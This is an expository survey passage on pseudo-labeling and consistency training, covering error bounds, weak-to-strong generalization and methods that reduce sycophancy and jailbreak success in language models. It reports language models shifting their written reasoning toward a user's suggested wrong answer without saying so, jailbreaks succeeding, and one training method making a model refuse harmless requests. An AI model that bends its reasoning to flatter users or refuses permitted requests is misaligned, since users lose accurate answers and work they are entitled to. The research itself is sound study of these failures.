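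This leaves open whether the older methods would help if they started from a pretrained model too. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, using the pretrained models CLIP and DINOv2. A simple classifier on top of the unchanged DINOv2 was already 91.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 with few labels, so they chose six harder datasets, including satellite photographs, eye scans and traffic scenes, and tested each with two label counts. They chose the training settings without a labeled validation set, which addresses one of Oliver and colleagues' criticisms of earlier comparisons.

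The table gives average accuracy over the 12 cases. LoRA and AdaptFormer are tuning methods that train a small number of added weights and leave the rest of the model unchanged. SoftMatch is a later method related to FixMatch that gives uncertain examples less weight instead of excluding them.

| Model and tuning method | Labels only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch | Pooled pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
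| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7% | 53.7% | 56.2% | 59.7% | 60.5% |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6% | 53.7% | 53.9% | 56.3% | 61.0% |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0% | 47.6% | 48.6% | 50.2% | 61.2% |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6% | 47.7% | 47.8% | 48.5% | 61.5% |

FixMatch did worse on average than training on the labels alone in all four rows. FlexMatch and SoftMatch also did worse than the labels alone in the DINOv2 rows. Results varied widely between tasks. On the satellite photographs, SoftMatch raised accuracy from 63.1% to 79.5% with DINOv2, LoRA and two labels per class. On a task of estimating distance in traffic scenes, with five labels for each of four classes, FixMatch lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 14.8%, worse than random guessing. Strong alterations may suit such a task badly because some change how far away a car appears to be.

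Zhang, Mai and colleagues took three cases in which SoftMatch had done worse than training on the labels alone, and reran it starting from the model tuned on those labels. Accuracy still fell during SoftMatch training in all three, for example from 68.4% to 63.5% on a texture dataset. But the starting models were only 45% to 68% accurate, so many of their first pseudo-labels must have been wrong.

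The last column of the table shows that unlabeled images could still be useful. Zhang, Mai and colleagues tuned both pretrained models with both tuning methods, then used each of the four resulting models to predict a class for each unlabeled image. The share of models predicting each class became the soft target for training a fresh copy of one pretrained model. They used every image, with no confidence threshold, and ran this procedure only once. Accuracy was 4.8 to 9.9 points higher than with labels alone.

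When a model instead learned only from its own pseudo-labels under the same procedure, the change ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.1. Voting can correct some mistakes that a single model would repeat in its own labels, provided the models make different mistakes. Part of the gain from voting must also come from knowledge passed between CLIP and DINOv2, so it does not measure the value of the unlabeled images alone.

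## Proofs of when agreement corrects errors, 2021–2024

Training on pseudo-labels can correct a model's mistakes or reinforce them. Wei, Shen and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) that correction outweighs reinforcement if most of the pseudo-labels are right and perturbations link the wrongly labeled examples to enough correctly labeled ones.

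### Ten wrong labels among 100

Suppose a class contains 100 photographs of dogs. Of these, 90 have the pseudo-label "dog" and 10 have the pseudo-label "cat." Perturbations link each mislabeled photograph to three correctly labeled ones, 30 in all.

A fully consistent model gives linked photographs the same answer. To keep the 10 mistakes, it must also misclassify the 30 linked dogs as cats, which contradicts 30 pseudo-labels. Calling all 100 photographs dogs contradicts only 10. If the model keeps only four mistakes, it contradicts the labels of 12 linked dogs and the six wrong labels it corrects, or 18 in total. So the consistent model that best fits the pseudo-labels corrects every mistake, even though nothing in the training data marks them as mistakes.

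### Expansion and separation

Let $\mathcal{B}(x)$ be the set of all allowed perturbations of an example $x$. Two examples are *neighbors* if their sets overlap, meaning that some perturbed copy of one is also a perturbed copy of the other. The neighborhood $\mathcal{N}(V)$ of a group $V$ consists of the members of $V$ and all their neighbors.

*Expansion* means that every small group within a class has a neighborhood several times its own size. If $P_i(V)$ is the share of class $i$ that belongs to $V$, the class satisfies $(a,c)$-expansion when

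$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V))\ge\min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}\quad\text{for every } V \text{ with } P_i(V)\le a$$

In the example, the 10 mislabeled dogs and their 30 neighbors make a neighborhood of 40, so $c=4$ for that group.

*Separation* means that perturbations rarely move an example from one class to another. Let $R_{\mathcal{B}}(G)$ be the share of examples for which at least one allowed perturbation changes the prediction of a classifier $G$. Separation requires $R_{\mathcal{B}}(G^\star)\le\mu$ for a small $\mu$, where $G^\star$ is the classifier that is always right.

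Stronger perturbations tend to raise $c$, because they link more examples, but they can also raise $\mu$, as mirroring does when it turns a b into a d.

### The error bound

Wei and colleagues analyzed the classifier that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(G)=\frac{c+1}{c-1}L_{0\text{-}1}(G,G_{\text{pl}})+\frac{2c}{c-1}R_{\mathcal{B}}(G)-\mathrm{Err}(G_{\text{pl}})$$

Here $G_{\text{pl}}$ is the model that supplied the pseudo-labels, $L_{0\text{-}1}(G,G_{\text{pl}})$ is the share of pseudo-labels that $G$ contradicts, and $\mathrm{Err}(G_{\text{pl}})$ is the share that are wrong. $\mathrm{Err}(G_{\text{pl}})$ is the same for every $G$, so it does not affect which $G$ is best.

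With $c=4$, the first weight is $5/3$ and the second is $8/3$. The table applies these weights to the dogs, assuming that the links stop at the 30 neighbors and the other classes look the same.

| What the model does | Labels contradicted | Inconsistent examples | Value of $\mathcal{L}$ | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the 10 mistakes | 10% | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Keeps them and calls the 30 neighbors cats | 30% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
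| Keeps them and is inconsistent on those 10 | 0% | 10% | 16.7% | 10% |

The last row shows why the consistency loss needs enough weight. If its weight were zero, the best solution would be to reproduce the pseudo-labels exactly.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the share of wrong pseudo-labels must be below one third in every class. Second, if $\bar a$ is the share in the worst class, the data must satisfy $(\bar a,\bar c)$-expansion for some $\bar c>3$. With $c=\min\{1/\bar a,\bar c\}$, any minimizer $\hat G$ then satisfies

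$$\mathrm{Err}(\hat G)\le\frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(G_{\text{pl}})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

The proof first extends the counting argument to show that a classifier's true error never exceeds its value of $\mathcal{L}$. The always-right classifier disagrees with the pseudo-labels only where they are wrong, and it is inconsistent on at most a share $\mu$ of examples, so its value of $\mathcal{L}$ is at most the right-hand side of the bound. The minimizer's value is no higher, so its true error is also at most the right-hand side.

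The first term is the part of the original error that may remain. For the dogs it is two thirds of 10%, or 6.7%. The counting argument above did better because the model there was perfectly consistent and the links were known. With $c=3$, the first term equals the original error, so the theorem would not guarantee any improvement.

The second term accounts for perturbations that change the right answer. With $c=4$ and $\mu=1\%$, it adds 2.7 points to the bound. At $\mu=1.25\%$, the bound reaches 10%, which equals the error rate of the pseudo-labels.

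A second theorem covers training without pseudo-labels. It assumes that $c>1$ for every group of up to half a class, and that the model is constrained to predict every class often enough, much as a class-balance term does. The most consistent classifier then recovers the true classes, though not their names (such as "dog"), with an error of at most $\max\{c/(c-1),2\}\,\mu$.

### When the links are missing

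Now suppose that the 10 mislabeled photographs all show one hairless breed, and that no perturbation links them to the other dogs. Their neighborhood contains only themselves, so $c=1$ and the theorem doesn't apply. A model that keeps the 10 mistakes is perfectly consistent, so the consistency loss doesn't correct them. Keeping them also contradicts no pseudo-labels, while correcting them contradicts 10, so the pseudo-labels favor the mistakes. Consistency training would likewise fail to correct a language model's habit that survives every rewording of the prompt.

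The argument also fails if most of the labels are wrong. Suppose 60 of the 100 dogs are labeled "cat" and perturbations link the whole class. Calling them all cats contradicts only 40 labels, compared with 60 for calling them all dogs, so consistency spreads the mistake to the dogs that had the right label. The guarantee therefore requires starting labels that are mostly right and perturbations that connect mislabeled examples to correctly labeled ones.

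Even when both conditions hold, the theorem describes an idealized procedure. The pseudo-labels stay fixed, which leaves out the feedback that occurs when a model keeps relabeling its own training data. The consistency term covers the worst allowed perturbation of each example, as virtual adversarial training tries to do, whereas FixMatch draws one at random. The theorem also applies to the best possible classifier, which gradient descent may not find.

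### Testing expansion on images

Expansion is hard to check because it is a property of all possible examples, not of a training set. Two photographs in a training set are almost never close enough to be neighbors, even if a chain of possible photographs connects them. Wei and colleagues proved that some simple artificial distributions expand. To test a distribution closer to that of real photographs, they used BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images, because they could search all the images it can produce.

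A classifier trained on generated images in ten broad classes, such as dogs, cars and fruit, got 6.26% of held-out images wrong. For 20% of a new set of generated images, a search found a very similar image that the classifier got wrong, differing by about 0.024 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier's mistakes therefore had a neighborhood about 3.2 times their own size, just above the required 3. If every smaller group expanded as much and separation were perfect, the theorem would guarantee an error of at most 5.7%. Training on pseudo-labels with virtual adversarial training lowered the actual error to 4.31%.

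The new classifier corrected 67% of the mistakes found by the search, and a higher share of those close to their starting image. This fits the theory, but the search could find only mistakes that had a near neighbor among the starting images, so it would have missed an isolated group like the hairless dogs.

In a second experiment, classifiers trained on one dataset supplied pseudo-labels for another. A classifier trained on MNIST digits was 57.3% accurate on MNIST-M, which shows the digits on colored backgrounds. Training on its pseudo-labels raised accuracy to 60.7%, and adding virtual adversarial training raised it to 79.8%. On street numbers, the same two steps raised the MNIST classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 38.3% and then to 41.7%. Both sets of pseudo-labels had too many errors to meet the theorem's conditions, but accuracy still rose, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.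 These are the best accuracies during training, mostly from single runs, so they are somewhat optimistic.

Accuracy on MNIST-M rose from 81.4% to 93.8% when Wei's group also let the classifier ignore the pseudo-labels that differed most from its predictions and become confident in those predictions instead. A similar idea later worked for language models.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) wanted an experimental stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They used pseudo-labeling with a teacher less capable than the student. They fine-tuned a small language model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones.

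They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student on weak labels}-\text{teacher}}{\text{student on true labels}-\text{teacher}}$$

In a side experiment on ImageNet, the teacher was 56.6% accurate. The student was 64.2% accurate when trained on the teacher's labels and 74.9% accurate when trained on true labels. Training on the teacher's labels therefore closed 7.6 points, or 42%, of the 18.3-point gap between the teacher and the student trained on true labels.

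The large language models were almost always more accurate than their teachers. On 22 text-classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it when trained by the smallest teachers. When predicting which of two chatbot responses people preferred, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

To stop the student from copying the teacher's mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a confidence term:

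$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, $f(x)$ is the student's prediction, $f_w(x)$ is the weak teacher's, and $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Over the first fifth of training, the weight $\alpha$ rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. The rounding threshold $t$ adjusts so that exactly half of each batch rounds to 1. Like a class-balance term, this keeps the student from giving every example the same answer.

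The second part of the loss is self-training with hard pseudo-labels. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.6, which is rounded to a pseudo-label of 1. With $\alpha=0.75$, the two parts combine into a target of $0.25\times0.3+0.75=0.825$. Training then raises the student's probability of "yes", although the teacher gives "no" the higher probability. Even if the teacher gave "yes" a probability of zero, the target would be 0.75. After the gradual start, a weak label can hardly overturn the student's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

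This term raised the median gap recovered on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest teacher was paired with the largest student. Smaller students did slightly worse with the term than without it. This is probably because a large pretrained model's own answers are already better than the weak labels, while a smaller model's may not be.

Without the term, students with much weaker teachers often improved and then got worse within one pass through the training data, as they learned their teachers' mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with error bounds implying that the teacher must be accurate and that the student should not train for too long.

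The pattern of the mistakes mattered as well as their number. In one test, Burns and colleagues built teachers whose mistakes the student could easily reproduce, and the student was hardly more accurate than its teacher. When they flipped the same share of labels at random, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Random mistakes are scattered among correctly labeled examples, as expansion requires, but mistakes that follow a simple pattern can cover a whole region.

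An explicit consistency loss, however, did not help on the text tasks that Burns and colleagues tried. They had the student rephrase each input and penalized differences between its answers to the two versions. Averaging the student's weights did not help either. Keeping only the teacher's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not at 70% to 80%. These were quick trials without careful tuning.

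### Expansion in text

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) adapted the expansion argument to a weak teacher and a strong student. If neighborhoods stay large when a small fraction of the links is ignored, the student only needs to give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbors, and no longer has to be stable under every perturbation.

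For a class in which the teacher gets a share $\alpha_i$ wrong, the student's error is at most

$$\frac{2\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}\,\rho\;+\;e\;+\;\alpha_i\Big(1-\frac32c\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of examples on which the student is not stable and $e$ is the share on which it contradicts the teacher. The bound holds only if $\rho$ and $e$ are not too large. Here $c$ measures how well correctly labeled examples connect to wrongly labeled ones. With $c=0.8$, any sufficiently large group containing half of the correctly labeled examples has neighbors among more than 40% of the wrongly labeled ones. These values are not comparable with the $c$ in Wei's theorem.

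Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb movie reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurred more often, and gave no label otherwise. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained text model, and two reviews counted as neighbors if a paraphrasing model could turn one into the other. The table covers the reviews the rule labeled. The bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the formula, and the last column gives the worst of five runs.

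| True class | Measured $c$ | Rule's error | Bound for the student | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones, as the bounds had suggested. On reviews with neither word, which the rule left unlabeled, the student's worst error rates were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones.

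The choice of student also matters. A classifier that only counts words could reproduce the rule exactly by detecting "incredible" and "horrible", and would learn nothing else. The pretrained student can't fit the rule's mistakes as easily, because it represents reviews with similar meanings in similar ways. Pretraining made it stable under paraphrase without a consistency loss. That may be why the explicit loss added nothing in the experiments by Burns's group, though neither paper tested this.

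The evidence is still thin, because it covers only one dataset and two classes and relies on an approximate search that may have missed the groups with the weakest links. Measuring $c$ also requires true labels to identify the teacher's errors, so it can't serve as a check when only unlabeled text is available.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result under different assumptions. In its framework, a student trained on weak labels does not converge on the right answers even with unlimited data, because both its original training data and the weak labels are biased. The two results are compatible, since Lang's bound can guarantee that the student makes fewer mistakes than the teacher without guaranteeing that it makes none.

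## Consistency between prompts in language models, 2022–2026

Pretraining makes language models stable under many rewordings, but not all. A model may answer a question correctly, then change its answer when the user rephrases the task or mentions a preferred answer. Consistency training treats both changes to the prompt as perturbations and trains the model to respond the same way despite them.

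### Different wordings of one task

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, used different wordings of the same task as the perturbation. For example, a model that answers "positive" when asked "Is the sentiment positive or negative?" about a film review should answer "good" when asked "Is this review good or bad?" Other researchers had already written between 4 and 15 prompt templates for each of the 11 datasets. Zhou, He and colleagues started with T0, a model with 3 billion weights that had learned to follow written task descriptions, but not for the tasks in these datasets.

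The loss compares the model's answers under two randomly chosen templates $r_i$ and $r_j$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\Big[-\sum_{y}\hat q(y|x,r_i)\,\ln p_\theta(y|x,r_j)\Big]$$

Here $\hat q$ is the model's distribution over the possible answers under the first template, with a stop-gradient, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each answer's text under the second template. Every template is the teacher in some pairs and the student in others, and the targets change as the model changes.

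The objective has no labeled term, so nothing in it penalizes a model for giving the same answer to every input. When Zhou and colleagues trained all of T0's weights to the end of the training run, the model collapsed on almost every dataset. On one task with three possible answers, accuracy fell from 46.4% to 8.9%, far below random guessing.

To make collapse less common, they tuned T0 with LoRA, which added about 1.7 million weights. They also needed a rule for stopping training before the model collapsed, and it had to work without labels. The rule could not rely on the consistency loss, because that loss is lowest when the model has collapsed.

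### A stopping rule without labels

The rule uses *Fleiss' kappa*, a statistic from 1971 for measuring agreement between human raters. It compares how often the templates agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e},\qquad \bar P_e=\sum_j q_j^2$$

$\bar P$ is the share of template pairs that give the same answer, averaged over the examples, and $q_j$ is the share of all predictions that are answer $j$.

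Suppose there are two possible answers and ten templates, and on every example nine templates give the same answer and one gives the other. Then 36 of the 45 pairs match, so $\bar P=0.8$. If the majority answer is "yes" on half of the examples and "no" on the other half, chance agreement is 0.5 and $\kappa=0.6$. If the majority answer is "yes" on every example, $\bar P$ is still 0.8, but 90% of all predictions are "yes", so chance agreement rises to $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$ and $\kappa$ drops to −0.11. Zhou and colleagues always saw $\kappa$ fall steadily during a collapse, so they kept the version of the model from just before the fall began.

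The table gives accuracy on six of the datasets, with predictions averaged over all templates. "Same template" is a control in which the model learns to answer each template only from its own predictions on that template.

| Task | T0 | Same template | Across templates | $\kappa$ before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 64.6% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 0.64 → 0.66 |
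| ANLI R1 (the same, made harder) | 34.6% | 36.1% | 38.4% | 0.22 → 0.15 |
| COPA (choose a cause or effect) | 78.0% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 0.59 → 0.70 |
| HellaSwag (choose an ending) | 27.8% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 0.16 → 0.40 |
| WIC (does a word keep its meaning?) | 50.3% | 50.3% | 55.4% | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 69.2% | 69.2% | 58.3% | 0.26 → 0.46 |

Accuracy rose on nine of the 11 datasets. On COPA and HellaSwag, most of the gain also appeared in the control, so that part came from ordinary self-training. On RTE, almost none of the gain appeared in the control, but Zhou and colleagues had used RTE's labeled validation examples to choose their training settings, so that result is not entirely label-free. With the largest T0 model, which has 11 billion weights, HellaSwag accuracy rose from 34.4% to 45.0%, both very low scores by later standards.

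On RTE, the stopping rule mattered more than LoRA. Training only LoRA's added weights gave 75.2% accuracy with the rule and 54.0% without it, while training all the weights with the rule gave 75.8%.

The rule failed on WSC, where agreement between templates rose from 0.26 to 0.46 while accuracy fell by 11 points. An earlier version of the same model had been more accurate than T0. $\kappa$ cannot detect this kind of confirmation bias, because a model that gets every question wrong, but gives the same answer to it under every template, has a $\kappa$ of 1 as long as it uses more than one answer across the questions. On ANLI R1, accuracy rose and agreement fell.

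Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of unlabeled examples on two datasets. Ten examples were enough for a large part of the gain, and adding more soon stopped helping. A model can hardly learn a new task from ten unlabeled examples, so the training probably brought out abilities T0 already had.

### Bias-augmented consistency training

Sycophancy involves a different perturbation. The user adds an opinion, and the model adopts it. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning can also shift to support the user's answer, usually without mentioning that the user suggested it.

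Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tried to remove this effect from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Their method, BCT, has four steps:

1. Give the model a clean prompt and sample one response, including its reasoning.
2. Store that response as the target. It stays fixed from here on.
3. Make a cued prompt by adding a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", with the letter chosen at random.
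4. Fine-tune the model to produce the stored response when it sees the cued prompt.

The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on each token $y_t$ of the stored response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta)=-\sum_t\ln p_\theta\big(y_t\,|\,y_{<t},\,x_{\text{cued}}\big),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\,|\,x_{\text{clean}})$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens of the response before $y_t$.

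Suppose the clean prompt asks for 17 × 6 and offers (A) 102, (B) 96 and (C) 112. The model calculates that 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, adds them to get 102, and answers A. The cued prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is B. The model now often starts differently, perhaps by estimating that 17 × 6 is a little under 100, and answers B.

During fine-tuning, the model sees the cued prompt followed by the stored response. If it gives the first step of the correct reasoning a probability of 0.55, that step contributes $-\ln 0.55\approx 0.60$ to the loss. Once the text has reached 102, the letter A is nearly certain whatever the user said, and at a probability of 0.98 it contributes only 0.02. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the step where the honest and sycophantic reasoning diverge. This may be one reason BCT worked better with written reasoning than with bare answers.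 Across cues absent from the training data, it cut biased reasoning by 37% with written reasoning and by 30% without.

Because the letter is random, the user's suggestion is sometimes right. If the user correctly suggests A and the model's clean answer was also A, the target response still ends in A, so the model can't lower its loss by always contradicting the user. But if the clean answer was C, the target is C even though the user was right.

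The loss does not use correct answers. The method uses them only to write one version of the cue, in which the user says "I don't think the answer is" followed by the correct letter.

### How far the effect spread

Chua and colleagues measured the *biased reasoning rate*, which is how often a model picks a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it, minus how often it picks that answer without the cue. If the model gives the wrong answer 96 in 35% of responses to the cued prompt and 12% of responses to the clean one, the rate is 23 percentage points. They trained the model on one cue, a user's suggested answer, and tested it on eight others, using questions from different datasets. For the "Are you sure?" cue and the order of the options, the rate is how often the answer changes.

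The control in the table is self-training on the same amount of text. The model learned to reproduce its own clean responses to the clean prompts, so its training data contained no cues.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| A wrong answer already in the model's reply | 33% | 32% | 25% |
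| Same question shown earlier with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| A black square that marked earlier correct answers | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| The outcome of a bet, when judging if it was wise | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| The order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

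BCT reduced biased reasoning by 86% on the trained cue and by 37% on the other cues. Part of each reduction came from further fine-tuning alone, since the control also improved. Relative to the control, the reductions are about 81% and 28%.

Transfer to other cues depended on varying the wording of the training cue. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion. With a single wording, the reduction on untrained cues was only 20%, compared with 12% for the control.

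BCT did not make the model more consistent across rewordings of the question itself, a perturbation close to the one Zhou's group had used. The entropy of the answers over ten paraphrases of each question was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after, whether or not the training data contained cues. Option order is another limit, because every prompt has to list the options in some order and none is a clean prompt that could supply the target.

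Accuracy on clean prompts was 61.7% before training, 59.4% after BCT and 59.9% for the control, differences within the margin of error. On a set of tasks that ask a model to repeat a user's mistakes exactly, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, which suggests that the model had become somewhat too willing to disregard what users write.

### BCT beside unsupervised data augmentation

BCT has the same basic design as UDA, the semi-supervised method of Xie and colleagues, but most of the parts are different.

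| | UDA | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the target | The current model's prediction on the original example | A response from the initial model to the clean prompt |
| Form of the target | Probabilities for every class, sharpened | One sampled text |
| Perturbation | Heavy image alterations or paraphrases | An added cue |
| Does the teacher move? | Yes, at every step | No |
| Filter | Confidence threshold | None |
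| Other term in the loss | Cross-entropy on labeled examples | Cross-entropy on the model's own answers to general instructions |

The fixed teacher removes the feedback loop behind confirmation bias because the target never changes. But if the initial model answers 60% of the clean samples incorrectly, about 60% of the stored responses will be wrong, however long training continues.

Sampling the stored responses also pushes the model toward certainty less than the usual hard pseudo-label does. If a model answers A in 70% of samples, then over many similar questions A is the target 70% of the time, so the best fit is a probability of 0.70 rather than 1. On a single question, the model still trains on only one response and can memorize it.

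The last row of the table shows BCT's biggest disadvantage compared with UDA. In UDA, a labeled example can contradict a wrong target. Half of BCT's training examples are general instructions, but the model wrote the answers to those too, so they contain no outside information about which answers are true. They do help the model keep following instructions. On a standard test, it scored 8.41 out of 10 with them and 8.25 without.

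BCT therefore depends on the initial model's accuracy on clean prompts. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the training questions ranged from 59% to 91% across datasets, so roughly a fifth of the stored responses probably ended in a wrong answer. Even so, accuracy on new questions with a wrong suggestion rose from 48.0% to 59.0%, close to the trained model's accuracy on clean prompts. With mostly correct targets, the model gained more from ignoring wrong suggestions than it lost from copying some wrong answers. However, this test used only wrong suggestions, which favors any model that has learned to ignore users.

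### Matching internal activations

BCT needs a written response for every example. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked whether it would be enough to match the model's internal state as it reads the prompt. For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. If these numbers were the same with and without the cue, the cue could not affect the answer through them.

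They first tested this without further training the model. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on the clean prompt and saved its activations, then overwrote the activations on the cued prompt with the saved ones, a technique called *activation patching*. Patching every layer at every token of the prompt raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Patching a single layer raised it to 65%.

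Activation consistency training, or ACT, tries to build this effect into the weights. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{cued}})-\mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the residual stream at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. As in BCT, the target comes from the initial weights $\theta_0$.

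The two prompts have different lengths, so the average covers only the tokens they share at the end. If "I think it's B" comes before the question about 17 × 6, the shared part is the question and its options. Training on all token positions made the model's behavior diverge. Even on the shared tokens, Irpan and colleagues had to weight the loss by only 0.0001, because small changes to the activations could change behavior greatly.

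They compared ACT and BCT with two other methods. One was fine-tuning on *stale* targets, the responses that Chua's group had collected from GPT-3.5. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the clean response relative to the model's response to the cued prompt. In each cell of the table, the first percentage is how often the model avoided the user's wrong answer, and the second is its accuracy without a cue on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions.

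| Model | Before | Stale targets | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
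| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

On the four Gemma models, ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. The gains were much smaller on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025, which already avoided most of the wrong suggestions and so had less room to improve. BCT's gain was about three points. ACT's gain was within the margin of error, and it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

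ACT also did much worse than patching on Gemma 2 2B, reaching 64% compared with 86% when Irpan and colleagues replaced the activations directly. This may be partly because patching covered the whole prompt, while training covered only the shared ending.

The stale targets hurt the strongest model, Gemini, the most. Its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's responses. For a different task, Irpan's group used targets from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and accuracy after training was 84.9%, compared with 85.4% using the model's own fresh responses. That difference is within the margin of error, so targets from a model only one generation older may do little harm.

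The other task was resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model fulfill a harmful request it would refuse if asked directly. On one test set, BCT lowered the share of successful jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, and ACT lowered it to 52.2%. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On a set of requests that only look harmful, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% with BCT and to 95.2% with ACT.

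For this task, Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model had refused the direct request and complied with the reworded one, so every target was a response they already knew they wanted. This filter provides some of the information that labels provide in semi-supervised learning, and it guards against making a model consistently unsafe. It is much harder to apply to factual questions, because someone would need to know the answers.

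ACT and BCT seem to reduce sycophancy in different ways. Training Gemma 3 4B with BCT moved its activations on the two prompts further apart, and training with ACT hardly lowered the BCT loss. A model can therefore answer the two prompts consistently without processing them similarly.

### Attention and MLP targets

The residual stream combines the results of two kinds of computation in each layer. *Attention* determines which earlier tokens each token draws information from, and a small network called the *MLP* then processes that information. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried each as a consistency target in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*.

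Their attention method compares attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. In the example, a model working on 17 × 6 might draw mostly on the two numbers when the prompt is clean and shift some of that attention elsewhere when the user suggests B. Training penalizes the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

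where $P$ and $Q$ are the attention weights on the clean and cued prompts. It is zero when they are identical. For weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), it is about 0.13.

The MLP method compares the activations $h$ and $\tilde h$ inside the MLP on the two prompts, using the cosine distance

$$1-\frac{\tilde h\cdot h}{\|\tilde h\|\,\|h\|}$$

Cosine distance depends on the direction of vectors and ignores their size. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine distance of zero, though the squared distance that ACT uses would be 25. Gautam and colleagues kept the MLPs frozen and trained only a small set of added weights in the attention layers, so training could lower the loss only by changing the information that reaches the MLPs.

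On sycophancy, attention matching cut the biased reasoning rate on untrained cues to 1.9% of its original level, and MLP matching cut it to 19%, averaged over five models with 4 to 27 billion weights. Both did substantially better than BCT. Irpan's group had found BCT and ACT about equal on sycophancy, so matching internal states looks at least competitive with BCT.

Some models produce increasingly distressed responses when a user rejects their answers many times in a row. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) nearly eliminated this distress in Gemma 3 27B, but matching attention, MLP activations or the residual stream made it worse. The distress develops over the model's own earlier responses, and the matching methods compare only the parts that the clean and cued prompts share.

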